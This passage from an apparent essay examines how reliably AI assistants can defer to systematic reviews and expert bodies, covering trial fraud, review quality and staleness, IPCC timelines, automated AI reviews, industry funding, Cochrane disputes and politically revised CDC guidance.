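Standard checks for risk of bias are poor at catching fraud, because a person who invents a trial can describe a perfect design.

Five of the researchers who investigated the ivermectin trials proposed a stricter rule in a letter to *Nature Medicine*, which Medical Brief reprinted. According to the research news service Scimex, they wanted reviewers to include a study only if they could see its data on individual patients. The five acknowledged that this would overturn a nearly universal practice. A reply in the same journal, *Meta-analyses based on summary data can provide timely, thorough and reliable evidence* (2022), defended the usual use of summary data. The stricter rule would probably have stopped the Egyptian trial from misleading reviewers. It would also exclude honest trials, including many older ones, whose investigators cannot or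 will not share their records.

Cochrane took a less drastic approach in 2021, when it adopted a policy on "problematic studies", whose data or findings raise serious questions about their trustworthiness, even if no journal has retracted them. Reviewers must exclude retracted studies from their analyses and can set other problematic studies aside while they ask the investigators for an explanation. A group led from the University of Manchester has since developed INSPECT-SR, a checklist for assessing the trustworthiness of randomised trials in reviews. Its users look for retractions and expressions of concern, check the trial's registration and ethical approval, and search for copied text and implausible results. An AI assistant could do some of these checks itself, such as checking whether the reported deaths fall within the dates of the trial.

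### Reviews of very different quality

Anyone can call a paper a "systematic review". In 2016 Ioannidis argued that researchers were mass-producing reviews, and that most were unnecessary, misleading or affected by conflicts of interest such as industry funding. He estimated that only about 3% of meta-analyses were both sound and clinically useful. This was a rough judgement, not a count, and the other 97% included sound but redundant reviews. Still, an assistant that defers to whichever review a search returns first will often rely on poor work.

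Some reviews also contain errors of analysis. *Reliability of meta-analyses in ecology and evolution* recalculated 39 average effects from the reviewers' published data. In 6 of the 39, the recalculation found a clear effect where the original review had reported none. The changes were small, always less than 0.2 on the scale the reviews used. The data in nine of the meta-analyses showed signs of publication bias, and in three of those the reviewers had not checked for it.

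Better organisations produce more careful reviews, but careful reviewers often find that the evidence is weak. The Campbell Collaboration does for social policy roughly what Cochrane does for medicine. Lian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Extent of the Use of GRADE in Campbell Systematic Reviews*, examined 234 of its reviews and found only 45 that had used GRADE properly to rate the certainty of their findings. Those 45 contained ratings for 858 outcomes:

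| Certainty | Share of outcomes |
|---|---|
| High | 3.7% |
| Moderate | 19.8% |
| Low | 33.9% |
| Very low | 42.5% |

Of the outcomes studied only through randomised trials, 30% were rated high or moderate, compared with 3% of those studied without any randomised trials. The other 80% or so of Campbell reviews have no usable rating for an assistant to pass on.

### Whether certainty ratings predict which findings last

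If certainty ratings work, high-certainty findings should hold up against new research much more often than low-certainty ones. Gartlehner and colleagues tested this in 2016, using a version of GRADE that American review centres had adopted. From Cochrane findings rated high, they prepared 160 documents, many containing only the evidence a reviewer would have had at an earlier date. Professional reviewers graded each document without seeing the full set of trials, and the researchers checked whether the estimate in the document matched the estimate from all the trials.

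The grades were poor predictors of which findings would hold up. Findings with high grades held up less often than experts had expected, and findings with low grades held up more often. The grades scored between 0.56 and 0.58 on an index of how well they separated stable estimates from unstable ones, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

This is a serious problem for any rule that relies on ratings, but the test included only findings that eventually earned a high rating. It therefore contained no treatment like magnesium, whose apparent benefit disappeared entirely. Ratings might predict that kind of reversal better than they predict smaller changes. A good test would take the ratings reviewers gave before large trials began and count how many findings at each level held up in those trials.

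### The error rate each view can claim

LeLorier and colleagues' results suggest that an assistant that always defers to meta-analyses would be wrong about a third of the time if it reported whether a treatment works, and about a fifth of the time if it reported only the direction of the effect. These figures apply to questions important and unsettled enough to prompt a large trial, so the error rate for all medical questions is probably lower. In psychology, an assistant that quoted the pooled estimate would typically overstate the effect about threefold.

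Nobody has measured how an assistant that weighs each case on its merits would have done on the same questions. General suspicion of favourable meta-analyses would not have helped, because 13 of the 19 positive results in the sample held up. To do better than deferring, the assistant would have had to reject the six that failed and fewer than six of those that held up. Small numbers of patients, a lopsided funnel plot and an implausibly large effect are useful warning signs. The evidence for magnesium had all three, but experts in the field still believed in the treatment.

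The error rate for conditional deference depends on when the user asks. In 1993 an assistant following the five exceptions would have found no retraction and no large trial that contradicted the magnesium meta-analysis, so it would have made the same mistake as an assistant that always deferred, unless a low certainty rating had made it more cautious. After 1995 the exception for large new studies would have corrected the mistake. That exception would remove all 13 errors in LeLorier and colleagues' sample, but only because they defined the large trial as correct. In practice the gain would be smaller, because a second large trial sometimes contradicts the first.

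## How far reviews fall behind the evidence

The meta-analysis of magnesium was wrong when it was published. Other reviews become misleading later, because new studies come out and reviewers do not add them. Two studies have measured this lag, and their results seem to contradict each other.

In *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (2007), Shojania, Sampson and colleagues followed 100 reviews of drugs, devices and procedures published between 1995 and 2005. For 57 of the reviews, they found new evidence important enough to justify an update. The median time until such evidence appeared was 5.5 years, but it appeared within two years for 23% of the reviews and before publication for 7%.

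*The epidemiology of systematic review updates* (Bastian, Doust and colleagues, 2019) tracked 177 Cochrane reviews that had been updated in 2003. By the end of 2018, the median review had gone seven years without another update. But only five of the 2003 updates (2.8%) had led to a major change in a review's conclusion.

### What each study counted as a change

Most of the difference comes from what each team counted. Shojania and colleagues counted a signal when a main result gained or lost statistical significance, when an effect changed in size by at least half, or when new evidence revealed harms or caveats that would affect a doctor's decision. If a treatment's benefit shrank from a 20% reduction in risk to a 10% reduction, that was a signal, although a reviewer could still write that the treatment "probably reduces" the risk. Bastian and colleagues' 2.8% covers only major changes in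 the reviewers' conclusions.

The samples also differed. Shojania and colleagues took their reviews from ACP Journal Club, a digest of research for practising doctors, so those reviews mostly covered treatments that researchers were still studying. Cochrane's reviews include many topics on which few new studies appear. The median review in Bastian and colleagues' sample had 10 studies after the 2003 update and 14 in 2018.

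Finally, a small part of the gap exists because the 2.8% describes a single update, while Shojania and colleagues followed each review for years. If each update had a 2.8% chance of changing the conclusion, the chance over three updates would be about 8% (1 − 0.972³), far below 57%. Other Cochrane figures are also low; in one set of 254 updated reviews, 23 (9%) reached a different conclusion.

Shojania and colleagues may have overestimated how often reviews go out of date, because they did not consult specialists in each field, who might have dismissed some of the signals. The Cochrane study may have underestimated how often conclusions change, since Cochrane's authors often update their own reviews and may be reluctant to announce that they have changed their minds.

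An assistant can therefore rely on an old review more for whether a treatment works than for how well it works or what harm it does. Even then, a low overall rate of changed conclusions is a poor guide to how often the review is out of date when sources conflict. Suppose newer evidence has overturned 5% of 1,000 reviews. If users come across a large contradictory study for 80% of the overturned reviews and, because of chance or differences between patients, for 10% of the rest, they would see conflicts for 40 outdated reviews and 95 sound ones. The review would then be out of date in about 30% of conflicts, six times the overall rate.

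### Which reviews age fastest

Reviews on heart disease and circulation aged fastest in the 2007 study. At any given time, such a review was 2.7 times as likely as others to receive its first signal, though the interval ran from 1.4 to 5.3. Reviews whose original studies disagreed with one another aged about twice as fast as the rest. Reviews with more than 13 studies aged about half as fast as smaller ones, probably because one new trial rarely changes a result pooled from many studies.

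These patterns are too weak to use as a rule, because no feature of a review significantly predicted whether a signal would appear within two years. An assistant therefore cannot tell from the review alone whether it is still current, and has to look for newer studies.

### Where the time goes

Reviews start to fall behind the evidence before they are published. *meta-pipe* (2026) cites estimates that a review takes about 1,100 hours of work and 67 weeks. Reviewers do their last search partway through, and the evidence ages while they analyse it, write it up and wait for a journal to publish it. Shojania and colleagues found that the median delay from last search to publication was 0.6 years for Cochrane reviews and 1.3 years for reviews in journals.

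This delay uses up much of a review's useful life. A signal appeared for 15% of the reviews within a year of publication, but for only 4% within a year of the last search. An assistant should therefore measure a review's age from its last search.

The longest delay usually comes after a review is published. Cochrane first planned to update its reviews whenever new evidence appeared, then every two years, and now updates them according to need and priority. Garner and colleagues concluded from this experience that keeping every review continually up to date is neither feasible nor sensible. Hoffmeyer, Andersen and colleagues found that by August 2020, more than half of Cochrane reviews had not been updated for more than five years (*Most Cochrane reviews have not been updated for more than 5 years*). Some of these did not need an update, because nobody had run a new trial or the question no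 longer mattered, but readers can't easily tell which ones unless the editors have labelled them.

An update may then take time to reach an AI assistant. A model's training text ends at a certain date, so the model misses later updates unless it searches for them. Even an update published before then may not displace the old conclusion, because guidelines, news stories and other papers will have repeated that conclusion for years, while the update may appear in the training text only a few times. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) used Cochrane abstracts to test whether models had memorised outdated medical knowledge.

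Searching the web can shorten this last delay, but the search may return an older version of the review or an article about it. The assistant must then notice that a newer version exists.

### The IPCC's longer cycle

The IPCC publishes a full assessment only every six to eight years. It sets a cut-off date for each report, and authors can include only papers that journals have accepted by then. The IPCC says the cut-off gives authors enough time to evaluate all the literature. The table shows the cut-offs for the sixth assessment, with the earliest and latest dates that governments are considering for the seventh.

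| Report | Cut-off, sixth assessment | Publication | Seventh assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical science | 31 January 2021 | August 2021 | April to May 2028 |
| Impacts and adaptation | 1 September 2021 | February 2022 | July 2028 to April 2029 |
| Mitigation (cutting emissions) | 11 October 2021 | April 2022 | September 2028 to July 2029 |

The IPCC takes only about six months to get from its literature cut-off to publication, which is quick for documents of this size, but the wait for the next assessment is much longer. An assistant that relies on the physical science report today is relying on papers that are almost six years old or older, and they will be more than seven years old before a replacement appears. The dates for the seventh assessment come from four options listed in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026).

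The timetable for the IPCC's Seventh Assessment Report could slip further. According to the IPCC's *Progress with the timeline of the Seventh Assessment Report (AR7)* (2026), governments began discussing it in January 2024 and plan to finish with a synthesis report by late 2029, but they disagree on the dates for the three reports before that. Many rich countries, small island states and the poorest countries want all three in time for the 2028 "global stocktake", when governments will review progress under the Paris Agreement. Basu (2026) reports in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* that China, India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia resisted this schedule, arguing that more time would protect scientific rigour and let more countries take part.

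In October 2026, governments failed for the sixth meeting in a row to agree on a timetable for the IPCC's reports. According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026), the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, had warned that the reports could be ready for the stocktake only if governments settled the dates by the end of 2026. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that on 4 December governments agreed on a budget for 2027 but put off the timetable until a meeting in March, after the deadline Skea had given.

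The IPCC's 2007 report shows how such gaps can matter. It projected a sea-level rise of 18–59 cm by the 2090s. This left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica into the sea, because the IPCC found too little published research to estimate it. Satellites had already shown some glaciers moving faster, but the models of the time could not reproduce this. The next full assessment, in September 2013, included an estimate for ice flow and projected a rise of 26–82 cm by the last two decades of the century. The reports used different emissions scenarios and starting dates, so the ranges are only roughly comparable.

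For more than six years, an assistant that quoted only the 2007 range would have given people too low a figure. But the report's summary stated the omission and added that the top of the range could be 10–20 cm higher if ice loss grew in step with temperature. An assistant that passed on these warnings would have done much better while still deferring to the report.

Switching to the newest study would also have been risky. In January 2007, a few weeks before the IPCC report came out, the oceanographer Stefan Rahmstorf estimated that sea level would rise 50–140 cm by 2100, based on how it had followed temperature in the past. His study came too late for the IPCC to consider. In 2013, the IPCC expressed low confidence in this kind of method, and its own range ended well below 140 cm.

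### Living reviews

Some reviewers try to keep up with the evidence through living systematic reviews, in which they search for new studies at short intervals and add them as they appear. Cochrane announced in September 2026 that its handbook would soon have a chapter on the method.

Living reviews suit questions that matter now and attract many new trials, but reviewers lack the resources to run thousands of them. AI can remove much of the routine work. In *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model*, a model screened titles and abstracts for a living review. It kept every study that the reviewers eventually included and cut the screening work by about 80%. Extracting data from complex studies remained difficult.

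Reviewers can also watch for new evidence without repeating the whole review. Garner and colleagues describe a method of searching the medical database PubMed for articles related to a review's three largest and three most recent trials. When Shojania's team combined this with a simple subject search, they found most of the important new evidence. They had to screen a median of only 71 new records per review, so an assistant could run the searches and screen the results while a user waits.

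Frequent updating raises the risk of false positives. Suppose a treatment does nothing, and reviewers test for an effect at the usual 5% threshold each time an equal batch of data arrives. The chance that at least one test has shown a false effect is about 14% after five tests and about 19% after ten. A living review can therefore report a benefit in March and withdraw it in June, even though nobody has made a mistake. Reviewers can prevent this by using stricter thresholds, but an assistant that recalculates an average whenever somebody asks will probably not use them.

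### Reviews run by AI

AI models can now do most steps of a review. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (Cao, 2025) introduced otto-SR, a system that reproduced and updated an entire issue of 12 Cochrane reviews in two days. Cao estimated that the same work would have taken people about 12 work-years.

The researchers first compared otto-SR with graduate-level researchers. These results come from a later version of *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*:

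| Task | otto-SR | People |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible studies correctly kept | 96.7% | 81.7% |
| Ineligible studies correctly rejected | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Data items correctly extracted | 93.1% | 79.7% |

For every 100 eligible studies, otto-SR would miss about three and the human reviewers about 18. In the Cochrane reviews, otto-SR found 114 eligible studies, while the original authors had included 64. Some of the extra studies were presumably new, and the authors had missed others. The added data made the main result statistically significant in two reviews and removed significance in one.

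The three changes in 12 reviews aren't directly comparable with Bastian and colleagues' 2.8%, because gaining or losing significance is closer to Shojania and colleagues' idea of a signal than to a major change of conclusion. Twelve reviews are also too few to establish a rate.

The two days do not seem to cover a finished review. In the later version, two people checked otto-SR's output before the researchers relied on the new results. The system had 146,276 records to screen. If it wrongly kept 2.1% of them, as its test score implies, someone would have to remove about 3,000 ineligible records.

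Outsiders have not been able to repeat the test because the developers had not publicly released otto-SR as of 2026, according to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*. The people tested against otto-SR were also not experienced Cochrane teams. *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026) cites research suggesting that about 15% of the data items in published reviews contain errors, mostly minor, compared with 20% for that group.

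A model could also have seen the published reviews during training, which would make them easier to reproduce. Researchers can make a similar mistake by adjusting their instructions to the model until it does well on the test questions. *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well*, by Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues, including Cao, examined 440 evaluations of models on review tasks. In 99.8% of them, the researchers did not report setting the test data aside before refining their instructions. But otto-SR used models such as GPT-4.1, which are far weaker than the best models of late 2026, so a system built today would probably be more accurate.

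Newer systems have had mixed results. *AutoSynthesis* (Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues, 2026) used a system to study whether AI-written messages persuade people better than human-written ones. The system found five of the seven studies in a recent meta-analysis by human reviewers and added three others, one of them irrelevant. Its pooled effect was 0.143 standard deviations in favour of AI (interval 0.059 to 0.226), compared with the human reviewers' 0.020.

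A user would learn from the automated review that AI is somewhat more persuasive, but from the human review that there is almost no difference. Taherinezhad and colleagues call this close agreement because the two estimates differ by less than 0.20, but that margin is too wide when the effect itself is smaller than 0.20. The automated system missed one study in its search and could not open the full text of another, which better access to journals would have fixed.

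Finding the right studies is difficult elsewhere too. *MetaSyn* (2026) contains 422 test tasks drawn from meta-analyses in *Nature* and its sister journals. One system that searched by keyword found 45% of the studies the meta-analyses included.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, went further and built a meta-analysis that updates itself on a schedule. AI agents follow a protocol that the researchers registered in advance, and look for experiments in which people worked with generative AI. By October 2026 they had included 420 papers. The same researchers had done a similar review by hand in 2024, when most of the AI systems were of older kinds:

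| Comparison | 2024 review | 2026 automated review |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The effects are in standard deviations. Both reviews found that AI helps people, but that a person and an AI working together do worse than the better of the two alone. The reviews agree even though they share almost no studies and the technology had changed completely. An assistant that followed the 2024 review would still have given the right general answer two years later.

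Automation does not remove every delay. Vaccaro and colleagues' system accepts only peer-reviewed papers, so it still has to wait for journals. If an agent wrongly rejects a study at the start, that study is also left out of every later step. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage themselves.

### Cochrane's position

Cochrane allows its authors to use AI if they can show that it does not compromise the rigour or integrity of a review. It recommends guidance, released in March 2026, that sorts uses of AI into five levels, from acceptable to unacceptable. For example, an author may use an AI agent to explore the literature, but not as part of the formal search. A human must check any protocol that a model drafts.

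Cochrane is also testing two commercial tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, in about 15 of its own updates. Gartlehner explains in *What makes Cochrane's new AI study innovative?* that researchers have so far measured how often AI tools make errors but not how often those errors change a review's conclusion, which is what an assistant's developer most needs to know. A tool that misreads 7% of the numbers may do no harm if the errors are small and scattered, but it may reverse a result if one is in the largest trial. Cochrane expected results by the end of 2026.

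### A document or a method

If a review can be rerun in days, a developer could train an assistant to defer to the review's method instead of the published document. Rerunning a registered protocol with today's studies would still protect against cherry-picking, and the answer would be current.

But a published review may include unpublished results that an automated rerun would miss, and named people have taken responsibility for its judgements. It also gives testers a fixed text, whereas two automated runs may give different answers. The hardest steps are the least automated. *meta-pipe* cites a survey of 37 studies, none of which used language models to write the protocol, rate the certainty of the evidence or interpret the results. *meta-pipe* attempts the last two, but its developers are still testing it against Cochrane reviews.

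A protocol can also go out of date. Rerunning Cochrane's 2021 review of beta-blockers would bring in REBOOT and the other recent trials, but the old trials would still dominate the result. Learning about present-day patients would require changing the protocol, perhaps by leaving out the oldest trials. Garner and colleagues advise reviewers to reconsider the question and the criteria before updating a review. If an assistant makes that change itself after seeing the results, it is weighing the evidence on its merits rather than deferring to a method fixed in advance.

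A developer could combine published reviews with automated searching by having the assistant keep a review's question and criteria and search only for studies that appeared after the reviewers' last search. If it found none, it could follow the review with more confidence than the review's date alone would justify. If it found a large trial that met the criteria, it could report the trial alongside the review's conclusion. The automation would mainly detect when a review is out of date, and a false alarm would do little harm because the user would still see the original conclusion.

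## Whether reviewing bodies can be captured and whether studies are easier to fake

A reviewing body is captured when a funder, government, industry or faction gains enough control over it to distort its conclusions. This is different from falling behind the evidence, which usually happens because reviewers lack time. If developers train assistants to follow a few reviewing bodies, whoever controls those bodies could influence what millions of people hear.

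The danger depends partly on how a developer writes the rule. The developer can list institutions to follow, such as Cochrane, the IPCC and the US health agencies, or can specify methods, so that the assistant follows any recent review with a registered protocol, a full search and a published appraisal of each study.

### Company money

Drug companies pay for some of the meta-analyses of their own products. *Cochrane reviews compared with industry supported meta-analyses and other meta-analyses* (Jørgensen, Hilden and Gøtzsche, 2006) matched 24 Cochrane reviews with other meta-analyses of the same two drugs for the same disease. Companies had supported eight of the other meta-analyses, and seven of these reached a conclusion about which drug to use. All seven recommended the newer drug without reservations, while none of the matching Cochrane reviews did. If funding made no difference, all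 seven differences would point the same way only about 1.6% of the time.

The estimated effects of the drugs were similar on average, so the bias was mainly in how the reviewers interpreted them. Both reviews of amisulpride, a drug for schizophrenia, found a lopsided funnel plot, a sign that unfavourable trials may be missing. Cochrane's reviewers advised caution about the result. The company-supported reviewers dismissed the problem because the manufacturer had told them no other studies existed. Seven of the eight Cochrane reviews also raised the newer drug's higher cost as a problem, and none of the company-supported ones did.

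An assistant could therefore avoid some of this bias by reading a review's estimates and stated doubts rather than its final recommendation. But it still needs to read the conclusion, because in Cochrane's magnesium review the pooled figure was misleading and the reviewers' conclusion was sound. Reviews whose estimates are similar on average can also differ widely in single cases. One company-supported review of the asthma drug salmeterol included only the company's own studies and found a clear advantage, while Cochrane's reviewers found only a trend.

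Jørgensen and colleagues also describe a case in which funding may have led to deaths. In 2001 a meta-analysis supported by Merck found no extra risk of blood clots in the arteries with its painkiller rofecoxib. Independent researchers found an increased risk, using publications that had been available to the first team. Merck withdrew the drug in 2004 because of clots.

Seven pairs is a very small sample, and the researchers worked at a Cochrane centre. Their larger follow-up, *Industry-supported meta-analyses compared with meta-analyses with non-profit or no support* (2008), found a smaller difference. In it, 40% of the company-supported meta-analyses recommended the drug without reservation, compared with 22% of the others, and chance could explain the gap.

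A rule to defer to Cochrane reviews would exclude most company-supported reviews. A rule based on methods would admit any that met its criteria, so it also needs a criterion on funding. Neither rule keeps company money out of the trials, and an independent reviewer who pools company-sponsored trials passes on their bias. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* describes a Cochrane review of 48 papers on company sponsorship, which found that company-sponsored studies reported more benefits and fewer harms than other studies.

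### Cochrane's rules on conflicts of interest

Cochrane has stricter conflict-of-interest rules than most journals, which usually require authors only to disclose their interests. *Cochrane Conflict of Interest Policy for Cochrane Library Content* (Macbeth, Webster and colleagues, 2020) sets out the current rules. A company with a financial interest in a topic cannot fund a review of it. Nobody who worked for such a company in the three years before the review began can be an author. The first and last authors, and at least two-thirds of the team, must have no relevant financial conflicts.

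Cochrane's earlier conflict-of-interest policy required only the first author and a majority of the team to be free of conflicts, according to *Cochrane’s plans to update its COI policy* (Tovey, Macbeth and colleagues, 2018). Cochrane let authors who had started under that policy keep using it until October 2025, so an assistant that relies on an older review may be relying on one written under the weaker rules.

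Even the new rules allow two authors in a team of six to have taken speaking fees from the manufacturer. If a company pays an author's university and the author has no control over the money, the author must declare the payment, but Cochrane does not count it as a conflict.

Authors must also declare non-financial interests, such as having campaigned for or against a treatment, but these never disqualify anyone. This is reasonable, since most people who know a subject well have opinions about it, but it leaves Cochrane less protected against factions than against companies. Pacheco, Latorraca and colleagues (2022) examined 260 Cochrane reviews and found that 133 had an author who was also an editor of the Cochrane group responsible for the review. Only five of these declared this as the policy required. Outsiders therefore often could not tell when reviewers' own colleagues were editing their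 work, though this doesn't show that any of the reviews was wrong.

### The HPV vaccine review

In May 2018 Cochrane published a review of vaccines against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes nearly all cervical cancers. It covered 26 trials with 73,428 women. In July three researchers wrote in the journal *BMJ Evidence-Based Medicine* that the reviewers had missed nearly half of the eligible trials and ignored evidence of bias. The critics were Lars Jørgensen, Peter Gøtzsche (a co-author of the 2006 study of company money) and Tom Jefferson, who later led the masks review.

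Cochrane's editors, Tovey and Soares-Weiser, replied in September in *Cochrane’s Editor in Chief responds to BMJ EBM article criticizing HPV review*. They said the reviewers had missed only a small number of studies, and that adding them made little or no difference to the main results. Jørgensen, Gøtzsche and Jefferson (2018) answered with a new count in *Response to Cochrane editors*. BMJ EBM's editors, Heneghan and Onakpoya (2018), then went through the dispute point by point in *Editors’ Review of BMJ EBM’s Analysis of Cochrane’s HPV Systematic Review*.

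| Who counted | What the review had missed |
|---|---|
| The critics, July | 20 trials |
| Cochrane's editors | 5 completed trials with 5,267 women, 7% of the review's total |
| The critics, September | At least 25,550 women, 35% of the review's total |
| The journal's editors | 16 trials, and extra data from 4 that the review already included |

The critics admitted forgetting to subtract male participants from three studies. The journal's editors asked for several corrections but decided that the article's title and conclusions were justified. One of the two editors, Carl Heneghan, declared that he had written 16 papers with Jefferson and shared a research grant with him. Cochrane's editors were judging a review that Cochrane had published, so neither group of editors was independent.

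Some of the disagreement about harms came from what each side counted. For the PATRICIA trial, Cochrane's reviewers used the number of women who had at least one serious adverse event, which was 835 in the vaccine group and 829 in the control group, a difference of six. The critics added up every type of event, counting some women several times, and got 1,046 and 982, a difference of 64.

Other criticisms were stronger. Three large trials, with a total of 21,441 women, reported serious adverse events only if they occurred within 14 days of an injection. With three doses, those periods covered about 3% of the four years. The trials also compared the vaccine with another vaccine or with its aluminium ingredient, not with an inert injection, so they could not show harms that both groups shared. Reviewers cannot fix either problem by adding more trials of the same kind.

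Critics can also make mistakes in their own syntheses. Jørgensen, Gøtzsche and Jefferson collected nearly 60,000 pages of the detailed reports that manufacturers write for regulators, and used them for a rival review of HPV vaccines. Bastian (2020), in *What the systematic review of HPV vaccine clinical study reports does*, argues that their review shows the risk of relying too much on such reports.

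In November 2025 Cochrane published two new HPV reviews, funded by Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Research. According to CIDRAP's *HPV vaccines provide strong protection against cervical cancer, 2 new reviews suggest*, one covered 60 trials with 157,414 participants and found a risk ratio of 0.99 for serious adverse events. The other covered 225 studies of whole populations and found about 80% less cervical cancer among girls vaccinated by age 16. Heneghan and Jefferson (2025), in *The Cochrane reviews on HPV vaccines*, still object that Cochrane's press release called the evidence strong, although the reviewers had reported a serious risk of bias in the population studies.

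A developer who told an assistant to follow Cochrane in 2018 would have done well on this question. The reviewers had missed trials, but the later, larger review had much the same results on serious harms. An assistant following a rule about methods would have had reason to lower its confidence because the search was incomplete, but not to reverse the conclusion.

### The expulsion of Peter Gøtzsche

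Gøtzsche co-founded Cochrane, directed its Nordic centre and sat on its governing board. On 13 September 2018, seven weeks after the HPV critique appeared, the board voted six to five, with one abstention, to end his membership. In a letter the next day, he called it a "moral governance crisis" and complained of a growing lack of scientific pluralism.

Four of the members who had opposed the decision resigned. Gartlehner, Hammerstein and colleagues (2018) called the expulsion disproportionate and wrote that removing "inconvenient members" went against Cochrane's ethos. Verbeek (2018) explains in *Statement of Cochrane Work Review Group Editorial Base on recent developments* that Cochrane's rules then required two appointed members to leave as well. The board's final vote on 25 September was unanimous, but half of the 12 people who voted the first time had left.

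The board gave different reasons. Cochrane (2018) cited years of disruptive behaviour and said that Gøtzsche had repeatedly presented personal views as Cochrane's, including as an expert witness in a criminal trial. Eleven members had agreed that he broke the trustees' code of conduct, so even most of those who opposed expelling him thought he had done something wrong. KQED's *Turmoil erupts over expulsion of vaccine critic from leading medical group* quotes the psychiatrist Allen Frances, who argued that Gøtzsche was free to hold extreme opinions but had no right "to cloak them with Cochrane's hard won mantle of neutrality".

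The published reasons concern conduct, and nobody has shown that the board changed a review to suit a faction, so the affair is weak evidence of capture. It is better evidence that a narrow majority can decide who belongs to a body, and that scientists inside it might become more reluctant to criticise its reviews. An assistant would not notice this reluctance, because it would only see reviews that fewer people had challenged.

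The affair also shows that rules naming institutions are ambiguous. For years, statements from the Nordic Cochrane Centre carried Cochrane's name whether or not they came from a review. A developer who writes "follow Cochrane" has to decide whether that includes press releases, editorials and the opinions of centre directors.

### How governments edit IPCC summaries

Governments accept the IPCC's long chapters as a whole, but every government present must agree to every line of the Summary for Policymakers, which most people read instead. Authors attend the approval session and can refuse any wording that contradicts their chapters.

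At the Berlin approval session for the 2014 report on cutting emissions, governments removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by income. Some middle-income countries feared that such groupings would weaken their position in the negotiations that led to the Paris Agreement. The economist Robert Stavins, who had led the chapter on international cooperation, complained that governments had deleted about three-quarters of the summary's text on that subject because any government could veto text it was uncomfortable with.

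Those deletions left the summary incomplete, but the chapters kept the material. Governments can therefore influence what the IPCC emphasises much more easily than what it finds. A developer can limit the problem by training an assistant to follow the chapters and use the summary as a guide to them, rather than simply to defer to the IPCC.

Approval also has a benefit, because countries with opposite interests in climate policy, such as Saudi Arabia and small island states, have to accept every sentence. If a finding survives, no government has persuaded the authors and all the other governments to drop it.

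### Whether climate assessments understate or exaggerate

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues concluded in *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (2013) that scientists, and the IPCC in particular, had more often predicted too little change than too much. Sea level is one of the clearest examples. Rahmstorf and colleagues had found that it rose by about 3.2 mm a year from 1993 to 2011, while the IPCC's central projection was about 2 mm a year.

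Brysse and colleagues mostly blamed scientific culture rather than governments. Scientists value restraint and expect criticism if they sound alarmist, so they demand more evidence for a dramatic claim than for a mild one. The error would then come from a shared habit rather than capture, though the effect on an assistant's answers is the same. Brysse and colleagues discussed selected examples rather than every projection, so their paper cannot show how often understatement occurs. They also acknowledged some cases of overprediction.

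People who accuse the IPCC of alarmism have evidence as well. Its first report, in 1990, projected warming of about 0.3°C per decade (with a range of 0.2 to 0.5) if emissions continued to grow. Over the next three decades the world warmed by about 0.2°C per decade, at the bottom of that range, partly because some greenhouse gases increased more slowly than the scenario assumed. The 2007 report on impacts stated that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035. That claim came from a campaign group's report, not from peer-reviewed research, and the IPCC admitted the mistake in January 2010. That year the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency checked the report's regional chapters and found nothing that undermined the main conclusions, but noted that the summaries concentrated on harmful effects.

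The IPCC's early projections ran somewhat high for temperature and low for sea level, so an assistant should not adjust every IPCC figure in the same direction. The Himalayan claim would have been the easiest error for an assistant to catch, because the report's reference list showed where the date came from. A rule to defer to certain methods, rather than to reviewing bodies, would have given that claim no special weight.

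### Official sources that change with politics

Government agencies are easier to capture than Cochrane or the IPCC, because an elected government appoints their leaders. For years, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stated on its website that studies show no link between vaccines and autism. The agency rewrote the page in November 2025 under the health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, as National Memo's *Kennedy Violates Agreement On CDC Vaccine Guidance, Putting Millions At Risk* (2025) reported.

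The new page described "vaccines do not cause autism" as "not an evidence-based claim", on the grounds that studies had not ruled out the possibility. *Let's Talk About the CDC's Warning on Vaccine Safety* (Pezzulo, 2026) reported that the same wording was at the top of the page on 23 July 2026. *Cassidy Says He'll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency's Autism Statement* (Funk, 2026) reported the next day that the agency had changed the page again but kept that description. In August, *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reported that Kennedy's own research had yet to produce evidence of a link. By then President Trump had ordered changes to childhood vaccinations and publicly blamed vaccines for a rise in autism.

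The page's argument depends on an impossible standard. No study can rule out an effect of every size, but it can show how large an effect could still be. Cochrane's 2021 review of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine combined two studies with about 1.2 million children and found a risk ratio for autism of 0.93, with an interval from 0.85 to 1.01. Children usually get that vaccine after their first birthday, so the review does not by itself cover every vaccine given to infants. In December 2025 a World Health Organization committee looked at 31 studies of vaccines more broadly and reaffirmed that vaccines have no causal link to autism.

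Under a rule to follow the CDC, an assistant that searched the web would have reversed its answer overnight in November, although no new evidence had appeared. One that relied on older training text would have kept the previous answer. Under a rule about methods, neither assistant would have changed its answer, because the page was not a synthesis and presented no pooled results.

In July 2025 the US Energy Department released *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions on the U.S. Climate*, which is a harder test because it looks like a review. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, had chosen its five authors, all known for doubting mainstream views of how dangerous climate change is. They argued that warming would probably do less economic damage than people commonly believe. The Environmental Protection Agency cited the report when it proposed to withdraw its 2009 finding that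 greenhouse gases endanger the public.

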